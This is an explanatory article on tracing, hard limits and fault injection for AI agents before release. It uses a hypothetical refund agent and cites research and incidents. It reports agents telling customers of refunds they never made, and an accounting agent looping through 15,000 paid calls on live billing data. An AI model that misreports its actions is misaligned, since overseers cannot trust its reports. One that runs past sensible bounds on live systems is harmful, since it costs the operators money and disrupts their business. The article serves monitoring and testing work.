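# Tracing, hard limits and failure simulation for AI agents before release

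## What is an agent's decision loop, and how can it go wrong?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. A language model on its own only produces text. When engineers connect it to a program that can query a database, send an email or make a payment, it can work through a task in several actions, choosing each one based on the results of earlier ones. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and reconcile accounts, where a mistake can lose money or damage records before anyone notices.

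Before releasing an agent, engineers can record everything it does in test runs (tracing), set ceilings it cannot exceed (hard limits), and make its tools fail on purpose to see how it responds (fault injection). All three practices apply to the agent's decision loop, the cycle in which the model picks an action, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model.

### One run of a refund agent

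As a hypothetical example, an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent has four tools: `get_order` looks up an order, `check_policy` returns the shop's rule for a given case, `issue_refund` sends money back through the payment service, and `send_email` writes to the customer. A customer reports that the kettle in order 4471 arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

The runtime, which is the ordinary program around the model, puts together a prompt from the shop's instructions, descriptions of the four tools and the customer's message. It then sends the prompt to the model, and this is a model call. What comes back is a tool call, a structured request that a program can run:

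`{"tool": "get_order", "order_id": "4471"}`

At this point the model has only produced a line of text, and nothing has happened in the shop's systems. The runtime then reads the line, queries the database and adds the result to the prompt for the next model call. A step is one model call together with the tool calls it requests, and the kettle example takes five steps.

| Step | Model's output | Runtime's action | Result |
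|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_order`, order 4471 | Queries the order database | Kettle, $40, delivered six days ago |
| 2 | `check_policy`, damaged item, six days | Looks up the rule | Full refund within 30 days, no return needed |
| 3 | `issue_refund`, order 4471, $40 | Calls the payment service | Accepted |
| 4 | `send_email`, confirmation to the customer | Passes the message to the mail server | Sent |
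| 5 | A closing note, no tool call | Ends the run | |

The full sequence of messages, tool calls and results is the run's trajectory. Stripped to its core, the runtime that produced it is very short:

```
history = instructions + tool descriptions + customer's message
repeat:
    reply = model(history)
    add reply to history
    if reply contains no tool call: stop
    for each tool call in reply:
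        result = run(tool call)
        add result to history
```

Real runtimes do much more. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, an explainer on OpenAI's coding agent, explains that the model does the reasoning at each step, while the runtime (there called the harness) executes commands, collects outputs, manages permissions and decides when the loop is over. That last job matters most here. In the short version above, the runtime stops only when the model requests no more tools, so if the model always requests another one, the loop never ends.

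A run can be long even when nothing is wrong. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls while answering a single user message. The prompt grows with each step because every model call includes the history so far. If the first prompt has *p* tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and each step adds *k* more, the model reads *np + kn(n − 1)/2* tokens in total over *n* steps. With a first prompt of 2,000 tokens and 500 added per step, the total is 15,000 tokens for five steps and about 2.7 million for a hundred, so twenty times as many steps require nearly 180 times as much reading. Providers often discount text they have recently processed, so the cost rises less steeply than the token count, but late steps still tend to cost more than early ones.

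A runaway loop sometimes stops when it fills the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one call. But OpenAI counts managing the window among the agent's responsibilities, and a common way to manage it is to shorten or summarise old history, which makes room for the loop to continue.

### Why ordinary tests are not enough

Most software tests fix an input and compare the output with the answer the programmer expects. This works well for `get_order` and the runtime, which are both ordinary code. It works much less well for the agent as a whole, because the shop's engineers wrote only four tools and a loop, and the model chooses the sequence of tool calls that leads from the customer's message to the refund. With one tool call per step, there are 4¹⁰ possible sequences of ten calls, or about a million, even without counting the different arguments each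 call could have. Nearly all of these sequences are absurd and will never occur, but nobody can list in advance the ones that will.

The path can also change from run to run. A model typically produces text by a weighted random draw among likely continuations, so the same complaint about the same kettle may lead to `get_order` first in one run and `check_policy` first in another. That difference is harmless. But a run that issues the refund *before* checking the policy is faulty, even though the kettle case still ends with $40 refunded and the customer informed. A test that checks only the end state would pass that run, and the fault would go unnoticed until a customer received a refund the policy forbids. If the faulty sequence occurs in one run out of fifty, a test that runs once will usually miss it, even if it checks the sequence of steps. For this reason, Anthropic, which makes the Claude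 models, makes several attempts at each task in its own agent evaluations, as it explained in a January 2026 engineering article.

The same article distinguishes between what an agent reports and what it has done. A flight-booking agent may end its run by saying that it has booked the flight, but Anthropic defines the outcome as whether the reservation exists in the database. For the refund agent, the outcome is whether $40 has moved. The closing note in step 5 is not evidence that it has. Strictly, neither is the "accepted" in step 3, because a payment service can accept a request and later fail to complete it.

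An agent's tool calls can also change outside systems. Engineers need to run tests repeatedly, but every real call to `issue_refund` moves money, so they replace the payment service with a stand-in during testing. The stand-in usually accepts every valid request and returns a well-formed answer, so an agent can pass every test without encountering an error. Engineers then don't find out how the agent behaves when a tool breaks until it happens with a customer.

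### The accounting agent

Suppose `get_order` returns the kettle's order with the price missing. The model might hand the case to a person, look up the order repeatedly, or guess a price and refund that amount. The runtime in the sketch above will carry out any of these.

Something close to this happened at a global financial-services company, according to Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a September report by Google's security consultancy. Much of the report concerns attackers. In one case, an intruder hijacked a developer's session with an AI coding assistant and spread a worm through about 100 internal code repositories. The accounting case involved no attacker. Pogorelec's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), on the trade news site Help Net Security, took its headline from the accounting case.

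*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026), a post on the blog of Workloft Labs, which runs its own agents, retells how a financial company's agent got stuck in a loop. The company had given the agent direct read and write access to internal billing databases to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent found a corrupted null value (null marks a missing entry in a database) and called a formatting tool to deal with the record, but the tool failed. The agent then tried one correction after another, and each attempt triggered more paid calls to outside services. It made over 15,000 of these calls in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

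These figures are second-hand and the company is anonymous, so outsiders cannot check them against its logs. If they are accurate, the system made 15,000 calls in an hour, or more than four a second, at an average of about $3.30 each. A model call often takes a second or more, so a single loop that waited for each answer before making the next call is unlikely to have kept up that pace. Probably each step sent out a batch of calls, or several loops ran at the same time. If so, a limit on the number of steps alone would have allowed far more spending than one would expect from a single loop making one call per step.

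Churchill blames a missing specification, because nobody had told the agent what "too far" looked like. That seems right. Churchill also argues that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught the fault, because there was no adversary, but this is true only of tests that imitate attackers. A test could instead have put one broken record into a copy of the ledger, which would have had a good chance of setting off the same loop.

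### What a trace, a limit and a rehearsal would each have done

A trace is the stored, timed record of a run. In the accounting case, it would have shown a failed call to the formatting tool followed by thousands of near-identical attempts to repair it. Someone watching live could have recognised the loop within a minute or two. But a trace cannot stop an agent, and this one spent roughly $830 a minute on average. An engineer who needed ten minutes to see an alert, understand it and shut the agent down would have done so after it had spent about $8,300.

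Alerts on spending are slower still. According to InfoQ (2026), Amazon's cloud logs a call to a model within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data a day later. An alert tied to the bill would have reached the accounting team long after the loop ended. Automatic budget cut-offs can also be late. InfoQ relays a practitioner's warning that Amazon's version acts only after the budget figures refresh, so a thief with a stolen access key could spend for hours before the block takes effect.

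The runtime checks a hard limit *before* each call and refuses any call that would exceed it, whatever the model outputs. Churchill imagines a cap that halts the agent at call 200. At the incident's average price per call and call rate, the agent would have reached that cap in under a minute and spent about $670.

Without a trace, engineers know only that the limit stopped the run at two hundred calls. They don't know whether the agent was stuck or halfway through an unusually large but legitimate reconciliation, and under pressure to get the work finished they may simply raise the limit. A limit also restricts only how much an agent does, so it can't prevent mistakes made within it. The refund agent can pay the wrong customer at step 3, well below any sensible limit. The accounting agent could write to live billing records, so even its first few attempts at a repair could have done damage.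 To prevent such mistakes, Churchill recommends narrower permissions, under which the agent may only propose a correction and a person or a second check applies it.

Rehearsing with a bad record, the simplest kind of fault injection, is the only one of these measures that could have exposed the accounting agent's behaviour before release. For the refund agent, this means having `get_order` return order 4471 with an empty price, connecting `issue_refund` to a stand-in so that no money moves, and running the agent several times. The agent passes if it refers the case to a human and fails if, for example, it invents an amount or never stops.

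That last possibility is why a rehearsal needs its own hard limit. The payment service is fake, but the provider charges for the real model calls, so an agent that loops in a test runs up a bill. The rehearsal also needs a trace. Without one, the engineers would learn that the agent failed to hand over the case, but not why. The agent may have misread the empty field, rejected the result and kept requesting a better one, or never received the result because of a bug in the runtime, and each of these problems needs a different fix.

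A rehearsal covers only the faults that someone thought to include. A team that has read about the accounting agent will test for null values, but may not think of an order in the wrong currency or a payment service that takes the money and then times out. The hard limit still caps the number of calls when an unrehearsed fault occurs, provided it covers the path that repeats. The team can then use the trace to write its next test.

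## What should an agent record at each step?

An ordinary log of the kettle refund would have a timed line for each model call and database query. When the shop handles fifty refunds at once, lines from different runs mix together, and an engineer can't easily tell which query belongs to which customer. Tracing avoids this by giving each operation its own record, called a span, and linking all the spans from one run.

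### Spans, parents and trace identifiers

A span holds an operation's name, its start and end times, whether it failed, and attributes, which are named values such as the tool's name or the number of tokens. It also holds a trace ID shared by every span in the run, a span ID unique to that operation, and a parent ID that identifies the operation that started it. The first span has no parent. A trace viewer can use these IDs to draw the run as a tree.

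Within one program, the tracing library usually fills in the parent automatically. When a call goes to another program, such as the payment service, the caller has to send the identifiers with the request. Under Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), they travel in a header like this one:

`traceparent: 00-7d1f0c3e9a2b4856b1c4e07f5a6d2938-c41e5b7a90d3f268-01`

The header starts with a version number, followed by the trace ID and the calling span's ID. The last two digits show whether the caller is recording the trace. The payment service reads the header and makes its own span a child of the caller's.

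Agents often reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to outside programs. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), a guide from a database company, explains that when the identifiers aren't passed along, the agent and the MCP server produce two unconnected traces. Even with the header in place, an outside payment provider rarely shares its spans with customers, so the trace ends at the shop's own call and the shop needs other evidence of what the provider did.

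### The refund agent's trace

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides libraries for producing traces, a protocol for sending them (OTLP), and standard names for their attributes, called semantic conventions. Ordinary monitoring lacks standard names for an agent's actions. Bertram (2026), in *Monitor Every GenAI Token with Grafana and Azure Monitor*, imagines a support agent that handles 40,000 conversations a month and whose bill suddenly jumps. The dashboard shows that every request succeeded in about a second, but not which model or tool used the tokens.

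OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI include an `invoke_agent` span for the whole run, a `chat` span for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. In a test with a stand-in payment service, the kettle refund might produce this trace:

```
Span                                   Start    Length   Tokens in / out
invoke_agent refund-agent              0.0 s    9.0 s
├── chat example-model                 0.0 s    1.4 s    2,000 / 40
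├── execute_tool get_order             1.4 s    0.1 s
├── chat example-model                 1.5 s    1.2 s    2,500 / 45
├── execute_tool check_policy          2.7 s    0.1 s
├── chat example-model                 2.8 s    1.5 s    3,000 / 50
├── execute_tool issue_refund          4.3 s    0.9 s
│   └── POST /refunds (stand-in)       4.4 s    0.7 s
├── chat example-model                 5.2 s    2.3 s    3,500 / 160
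├── execute_tool send_email            7.5 s    0.3 s
└── chat example-model                 7.8 s    1.2 s    4,000 / 55
```

The model calls took 7.6 of the 9 seconds, so a faster database would barely help. The order of the spans also shows that the policy check came before the refund.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and its companion document, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, define the attributes on these spans. The main ones are:

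| Attribute | Meaning | Value at step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | Kind of operation | `chat`, then `execute_tool` |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | Model the runtime asked for | `example-model` |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | Exact model that answered | `example-model-2026-11` |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | Tokens read, including cached ones | 3,000 |
| `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Tokens written | 50 |
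| `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | Why the model stopped writing | `tool_calls` |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | Tool that ran | `issue_refund` |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | Identifier of this tool call | `call_03` |
| `error.type` | Kind of error, if the operation failed | Absent |

The requested model name and the response model name can differ because a provider may use a dated version of a model when the request gives only its general name. If the agent passes its tests in November and misbehaves in December, the response model name is one of the first things to compare.

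`error.type` holds a short code such as `timeout` or `500`, and it appears only when an operation ends in an error. If a database returns order 4471 with the price missing, the operation still completes normally, so the span for `get_order` has no `error.type` and an engineer who searches for errors will not find it.

A query that adds up the token counts on every span in the tree can also count the same tokens twice. The `invoke_agent` span may carry a total for the whole run, in which case the query returns 30,000 input tokens instead of 15,000. In the talk *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, Groves (2026), an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, warns that a wrapper around an agent framework may duplicate spans the framework already produces, which can have a similar effect.

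### Fields to add to the standard ones

The tree has no span for a step. A model call and the tool calls it requested are siblings under `invoke_agent`, so a viewer can only infer from their timing that they belong together. That inference works for the refund agent but gets harder when a model requests several tools at once or a framework runs two loops in parallel.

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the attribute list in the project's main repository, has no fields for the step number or several other things an engineer would want to know about an agent. The project now develops the list elsewhere, so teams should check the current version before inventing names. They can add their own attributes for anything still missing, preferably with a prefix such as `shop.` so the names can't clash with later additions to the standard.

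| Field | Example from the refund run | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Step number | 3 | Which model call requested this tool call? |
| Run's stop reason | `finished`, `step_limit`, `handed_over` | Did the agent finish, or did the runtime cut it off? |
| Budget left | 9 of 12 steps, $0.41 | How close did the run come to a limit? |
| State fingerprint | `a91f07` | Has anything changed since the last step? |
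| Prompt and tool versions | Prompt 14, `issue_refund` 3 | Which instructions and tools produced this behaviour? |
| Proof of effect | Refund `rf_8812`, $40, completed | Did the money move? |

The standard's finish reason explains why the model stopped writing in one call, so it can't replace a stop reason for the whole run. If the runtime halts a runaway agent at its step limit, the last finish reason will typically be `tool_calls`, the same as in the middle of a healthy run. Similarly, `gen_ai.request.max_tokens` limits the length of one answer and doesn't record the run's budget.

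A state fingerprint is a short code computed from the data that the task is supposed to change. The same data always give the same code, so a repeated code suggests that the agent is making no progress. A fingerprint of the accounting agent's tool calls might have changed every time, because the agent kept varying its repairs, but a fingerprint of the broken ledger record would have stayed the same for as long as the repairs failed. The calculation has to exclude timestamps and request numbers, because they change at every step even when the agent makes no progress.

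OpenTelemetry has fields for the agent's version (`gen_ai.agent.version`) and the prompt's name (`gen_ai.prompt.name`). The prompt's name isn't enough, because someone can edit a prompt without renaming it, and traces from before and after the edit then look alike. Changing the wording of a tool description can also alter the agent's behaviour. OpenTelemetry has a field for the full tool definitions but advises against filling it in by default because of its size. A trace can instead record a version number or fingerprint of the definitions, which takes only a few characters.

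Proof that a tool call took effect has to come from the outside system, because an `execute_tool` span without an error may mean only that the payment service accepted the refund request. The service's own refund number, together with the result of a later lookup under that number, is better evidence. A real payment service may not complete the refund until after the trace has ended, so the lookup needs its own record with the same refund number.

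Tracing libraries normally send a span when it ends. If the runtime crashes during `issue_refund`, the unfinished span may never reach storage, and the trace will look as if the agent never attempted the refund. For actions that move money, the runtime should write a short log entry before making the call.

### Whether to store prompts and results

With the standard's default settings, the trace above would omit the customer's message, the policy text and the refund amount. OpenTelemetry advises libraries to record prompts, answers, tool arguments and tool results only if the user turns this on, because such content is often sensitive and large. An engineer could still see that the agent checked the policy before paying the refund, but not whether it paid $40 or $400.

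OpenTelemetry describes two ways to keep the content. The simpler one puts it directly on the spans, which suits test environments. The other keeps it in separate storage and puts only a reference on the span, which OpenTelemetry recommends for production systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic. Separate storage can have an earlier deletion date and stricter access rules. The stricter rules matter because a tracing vendor probably has looser access controls than the company's database, as Holloran (2026) points out in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*.

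Before release, engineers should record everything. The test customers are invented, the runs are few, and engineers need the full text to work out why a run failed. Deciding what to record is harder if the team builds its tests from copies of real orders, because tool results then contain names and addresses that the customer may never have typed into the conversation.

Content also takes up a lot of space, because the prompt grows at every step. If every `chat` span stores its complete input, a hundred-step run of the refund agent fills nearly 11 megabytes, although the last prompt, which contains the whole history, is only about 200 kilobytes. Storing only the new messages at each step avoids most of the repetition. But if the runtime shortens or summarises old history, it should also store the shortened version, since that is what the model received.

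A company can also remove sensitive text before storing it. The OpenTelemetry Collector is a separate program that receives spans, edits them and passes them on. Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026), a guide from a monitoring company, uses it to redact prompts and answers before they leave the company's network. One central filter is easier to check than separate code in every application, though a filter that looks for card numbers will miss a medical condition that a customer mentions in a complaint.

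Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, recommends that before turning on content recording, teams write a policy covering which environments may record content, what to filter out, how long to keep it and who may read it.

### Which runs to keep

Teams can keep every trace from a test suite of a few hundred runs. A released agent with heavy traffic may produce too many to store, so teams keep a sample.

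Under head sampling, the runtime decides at the start of a run whether to record it. This adds little overhead, and the flag at the end of the `traceparent` header passes the decision to other services. But the decision can use only what is known at the start. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that libraries should set early for sampling, including the operation, provider and requested model, and none of them shows whether the run will go wrong. If 20 of 1,000 refund runs are faulty, head sampling at 10% keeps about 100 traces, of which about two are faulty.

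Under tail sampling, the system holds all the spans until the run ends and then decides whether to keep them. It might keep every run that had an error, hit a limit or took more than ten steps, plus a random 5% of the rest. If 15 of the 20 faulty runs show one of these signs and no healthy run does, the shop stores about 64 traces, including at least 15 faulty ones. The other five faulty runs look normal, perhaps because the agent refunded the wrong amount without triggering an error, so each has only a 5% chance of being kept. Tail sampling also needs memory for all the unfinished runs and a time limit for runs that never finish.

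Sampling can break up a conversation too. If the customer writes back the next day, the agent's reply is usually a new run with a new trace, and the sampler may keep one trace and discard the other. The attribute `gen_ai.conversation.id` links the two traces, and Honeycomb's conversation view requires it on every agent span. A team that wants to keep whole conversations should base the sampling decision on this identifier instead of the trace ID.

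When content goes to separate storage, OpenTelemetry's design calls the upload code whether or not the sampler keeps the span. Unless the team's code checks the sampler's decision, the company can end up holding customer messages for runs whose traces it has thrown away.

### Alerts on steps, cost and repeated calls

Sampling saves storage, but alerts should count every run. Alerts also can't depend on the `invoke_agent` span, which ends only when the run does and so never arrives from an agent stuck in a loop. Tail sampling causes the same delay for any alert based on stored traces. The simplest solution is for the runtime to keep running totals for each run and publish them at every step. OpenTelemetry also defines metrics for token use and call duration, but these combine many runs, so they can show that spending has risen but not which run caused it.

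For the refund agent, which normally takes five steps, an alert at ten would be a reasonable start. An alert on repeated calls would count identical requests to the same tool, or steps with an unchanged fingerprint. Choosing these thresholds and telling a stuck agent from a busy one are harder problems that need data from many runs.

Cost alerts depend on token counts, and providers count differently. Holloran found that OpenAI includes cached text in its figure for prompt tokens, while Anthropic leaves it out of `input_tokens` and reports it separately. Suppose 3,500 of the 4,000 tokens read in the refund agent's last model call came from the cache. A dashboard that copies each provider's figure would show 4,000 tokens for OpenAI and 500 for Anthropic. Neither figure is enough to work out the cost. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the input costs as much as 850 uncached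 tokens.

Holloran's fix is to convert the counts before they reach the trace, so that `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` always holds the total and separate attributes record the cached part. The price list should stay out of the spans, because prices change while the recorded token counts remain correct.

OpenTelemetry's conventions put a model call and its automatic retries inside one span. Holloran explains that if the retry code is outside the span, a rejected request followed by a successful one looks like a single fast call. Because one span may then represent several requests, a team that uses spans to count calls should add the number of attempts as an attribute.

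### How settled is the standard?

As of April 2026, OpenTelemetry marks its generative AI conventions as "Development", so names and structures can still change. The fields marked "Stable" are general ones, such as `error.type` and `server.address`, that OpenTelemetry also uses for other kinds of software.

Some articles incorrectly report otherwise. CallSphere's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions for AI Agents in 2026* (2026) states that the conventions for client spans left experimental status early in the year, and Shah's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that the whole set became stable in June. According to Rubinlake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability*, version 1.42.0 of the main conventions deprecated the generative AI definitions in June and moved them to their own repository. Wang explains that the old definitions are deprecated only because they moved.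 The new repository had no official release by August 21, and on December 4 Holloran reported that everything in it was still in development.

Because of these changes, two agents in one company can describe the same event differently, since many libraries still produce the older names unless the user asks for the new ones. In the April text, for example, the count of tokens written to a cache is `gen_ai.usage.cache_creation.input_tokens`, while Holloran's December code uses `cache_write` in the same place. The setting that switches on content capture also has a shorter name in Holloran's article than in Greptime's guide from May.

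A wrong name usually causes no error. Groves warns that a dashboard that queries a name the agent doesn't use will show zero, and an alert on that figure will never go off. Teams can guard against this by pinning the version of the conventions they use and testing the output. OpenTelemetry's Weaver tool compares the spans a program produces with the official list of attributes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes the project's own trial, in which AI agents write tracing code for other frameworks, Weaver checks the results and engineers review them.

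### OpenInference and the trace tools

OpenInference, a rival set of names maintained by the company Arize AI, began before OpenTelemetry had usable conventions for language models. It uses OpenTelemetry's libraries and protocol, so its spans can travel through the same pipeline as any others. But most of its names for model data begin with `llm.` instead of `gen_ai.`, and a viewer built for one set may not support the other.

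In May, Groves put OpenInference in the lowest tier of a ranking because its adapter for other frameworks replaced OpenTelemetry's `gen_ai` names with its own. Groves works for a competitor and presented the ranking as a personal one. Arize AI has been working on the problem, and *GenAI Conformance*, the guide to its test suite, describes an option that writes both sets of names and a check of the output with Weaver. For a new agent, OpenTelemetry's names are the better default because more tools are moving towards them. A team already using OpenInference can switch on both sets or have the Collector translate the names, as Honeycomb's guide shows.

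Arize also makes Phoenix, an open-source trace viewer built around OpenInference. Phoenix is convenient for a team that uses Arize's libraries throughout, but a team that might later change viewers should record the `gen_ai` names from the start.

Langfuse, another open-source product, records model calls, document searches and other requests, and can group them into sessions. It accepts OpenTelemetry data. Rubinlake reports that the company presents this as a way to depend less on one vendor. Groves found in May that Langfuse's own library used `langfuse.` names by default and converted some `gen_ai` names into them, which makes its traces harder to use elsewhere.

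LangSmith is made by LangChain, the company behind a widely used agent framework. According to Rubinlake, LangSmith can trace popular frameworks directly, take in OpenTelemetry data and send its own traces to other tools. Rubinlake also warns that agent traces can quickly become expensive to store because they are large and deeply nested, and advises teams to decide early which traces to sample and when to delete them.

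Before release, an engineer may not need a hosted service. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* demonstrates the Aspire Dashboard, a free viewer that can display a recorded run as a conversation. It runs on the engineer's own computer, so test traces never leave the machine.

Model providers have started to supply traces themselves. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reported that Anthropic began a public test of trace export from its Claude platform in October 2026. This saves developers work on tracing model calls, but `issue_refund` runs in the shop's own code. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to write the spans for such tools themselves, and the `issue_refund` span is also the place to record the refund number.

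## How far does a trace explain a failed run?

An engineer looking at the trace of a suspicious refund has to decide whether the run failed, find the step where it went wrong, and work out why. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) makes similar distinctions and warns that a bad decision may become visible only many steps later.

Suppose a customer complains about four orders at once. One of them, order 5120, contained two lamps for a total of $60. One lamp arrived broken, so the right refund is $30. The model treats $60 as the price of one lamp.

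| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_order`, order 5120 | Lamp, quantity 2, total $60 |
| 2–4 | `get_order`, the other three orders | Correct records |
| 5 | `check_policy`, order 5120, damaged item, $60 | Full refund, no return needed |
| 6–8 | `check_policy`, the other three orders | The rule for each |
| 9 | `issue_refund`, order 5120, $60 | Accepted |

The shop loses money at step 9, but the wrong figure already appears in the arguments at step 5, and the model misread the record in an earlier call. No span shows an error, because every tool correctly executed the call it received.

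### Did the run fail?

In a test, the engineers know the right refund and can compare it with the one recorded by the stand-in payment service. After release, nobody has worked out the right refund in advance, and the agent's closing message is not a reliable way to check it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 customer-service runs from eight model families, using a benchmark that checks the final state of the database. In 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, the agent reported an action that it had not completed. In one airline run, the agent told the customer about a $686 refund that was not in the database.

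Many teams ask a second model to read the trace and judge the run. Advani tested five judges with five prompts and scored them by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false report as more suspicious than a randomly chosen success. Guessing scores 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, and the judges tended to accept a confident closing message as proof of success. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83.

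The judges were models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. A query can find some false reports without a judge. For example, it can return every run whose last message mentions a refund but whose trace has no `issue_refund` span. This query would not flag the lamp refund, because the agent did make the payment it reported.

Another approach uses the model's internal activations instead of the text. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, measured how far these activations strayed from those in successful runs. This measure detected failures with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.640 for transcript length alone. For failures without any tool error, the ones an engineer is most likely to miss, the AUROC fell to 0.624. They recommend using such a monitor to choose which runs a person reviews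 first. The monitor requires access to the activations, which companies that rent a model from a provider usually don't have.

### Sorting failures into kinds

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAST, a widely used catalogue of 14 failure types derived from a close analysis of 150 traces. The types fall into three groups: poor system design, breakdowns between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. The full dataset has more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven frameworks in which several agents share a task.

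A catalogue like this lets a team count its failures and see which kinds are common, but it doesn't show what caused them. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) points out that many successful runs in MAST's own data also contain verification failures. An engineer who finds one in a failed run therefore can't conclude that it caused the failure.

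MAST also leaves out many failures. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) gives a newer list of 65 failure types, drawn from published research and from problems recorded on the code-sharing site GitHub. About 63% of the GitHub failures belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. MAST was more detailed on coordination between agents, but the refund agent works alone, so much of that detail would not apply to it.

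### Finding the step

The Who&When benchmark tests whether a model can read the log of a failed run and name the agent and step responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Correcting the amount at either step 5 or step 9 would probably have made the lamp refund succeed, so the decisive error is the earlier one, at step 5.

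Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling 184 logs from 127 multi-agent systems, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. In the main tests, which used GPT-4o, the best method for identifying the agent responsible for the failure was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step responsible was right only 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, accuracy on the step fell almost to zero.

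Those scores are from 2025, and later methods have improved on them. *FALAT* (2026) describes a method that searches backwards and forwards along the dependencies between steps, and *TrajAudit* (2026) describes one for coding agents. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of agents that research a question and write up the answer.

| Source | Failed runs | Exact step found |
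|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o | Who&When, automatically generated systems | 25.5% |
| *FALAT* | The same | 46.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o | Who&When, hand-built system | 8.8% |
| *FALAT* | The same | 29.1% |
| *TrajAudit*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 102 coding-agent failures | 52.0% |
| *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, GPT-5.4 | 1,000 research traces | 14.9% (first error) |

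The percentages come from different runs and labels, so only the Who&When rows are roughly comparable with each other. In those rows, the better method still fails to identify the step that caused the failure in more than half the cases.

Part of the difficulty is missing data. Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not the prompts and context it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failures with complete traces and then removed parts of them. Its standard method found the right step 30% of the time with the complete traces and 17% with only the outputs. The shop would face the same problem with OpenTelemetry's default settings, which would leave the line `quantity 2, total $60` out of the trace.

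The traces in *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) are closer to what the shop would have, because they are stored as OpenTelemetry spans. Four annotators marked 841 errors in 148 traces, and models had to name the span and the kind of each error. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on research tasks and 5% on coding tasks. Some traces were too long for any of the models to read in full.

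In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026), a newer model, GPT-5.4, still scored only 14.6% and 1.4% when given the whole trace at once. When the same model judged each span separately, with extra checks on the run as a whole, the scores rose to 61.6% and 63.8%. The score is the share of *reported* errors that match the annotations, so it doesn't penalise missed errors. The team also works for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software. Still, the gap is large enough that a team using a model to review traces should probably have it examine one span at a time.

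High scores can also come from how people label the runs. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time on the data they examined. In most of their own failed runs, the agent had given up, and the label marked the point where it did. Only 66 of 596 failures had a step after which success was no longer possible. In the others, the agent could still have completed the task when it stopped.

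### Testing a cause by replay

The shop's engineers can't tell from the trace whether the model misread the lamp's price or correctly passed the order total to `check_policy` and then took "full refund" to mean the whole order. The first explanation calls for a clearer order record and the second for a clearer policy.

To decide between the two explanations, they can replay the run up to a chosen step, change one thing and let the agent continue. They might add `unit price $30` to the result of `get_order` in one set of replays, and change "full refund" to "full price of the damaged item" in another. If only the clearer order record leads to a $30 refund, the misread price is the better explanation.

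*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this from a recording. It restarts the agents but answers their early model and tool calls with the recorded results, after checking that each new request matches the old one. At the chosen step, it makes the change and switches to live calls. The outside systems must also be restored to their earlier state. If the stand-in payment service still holds the $60 refund from the original run, the agent may react to that refund instead of the change.

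One successful replay proves little, because the agent might have succeeded anyway. Luan and colleagues reran 536 failed tasks from the beginning with no changes, and the same failure returned only 68% of the time. Replaying the recorded early steps raised this to 81%. The runs varied even though the researchers had set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero.

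Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, deal with this by using a placebo. Their agents work in a simulated back office for an online shop, where they issue refunds, cancel orders and adjust stock. A second model reads a failed run, picks a step and proposes a different action. The agent then continues five times from the new action and five times from its original one, and the score is the difference:

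*effect = share of successes with the new action − share of successes with the original action*

Of the runs restarted at random steps with the original action, 27.7% succeeded. If an agent recovers on its own that often, a single success after a change is weak evidence that the change helped, but five successes in five restarts would happen by luck only about once in 600 such sets.

In one run, the agent paid a customer a refund for late deliveries and then sent an inadequate email. Most models identified the email at step 43 as the cause of the failure. With a rewritten email, the run usually succeeded five times out of five, compared with once in five for the original. Another model identified the refund at step 42 as the cause and raised it from 2.66 to 12.26. All five of those continuations failed, although three out of five had succeeded with the original amount. Someone reading the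 trace might have found either diagnosis believable.

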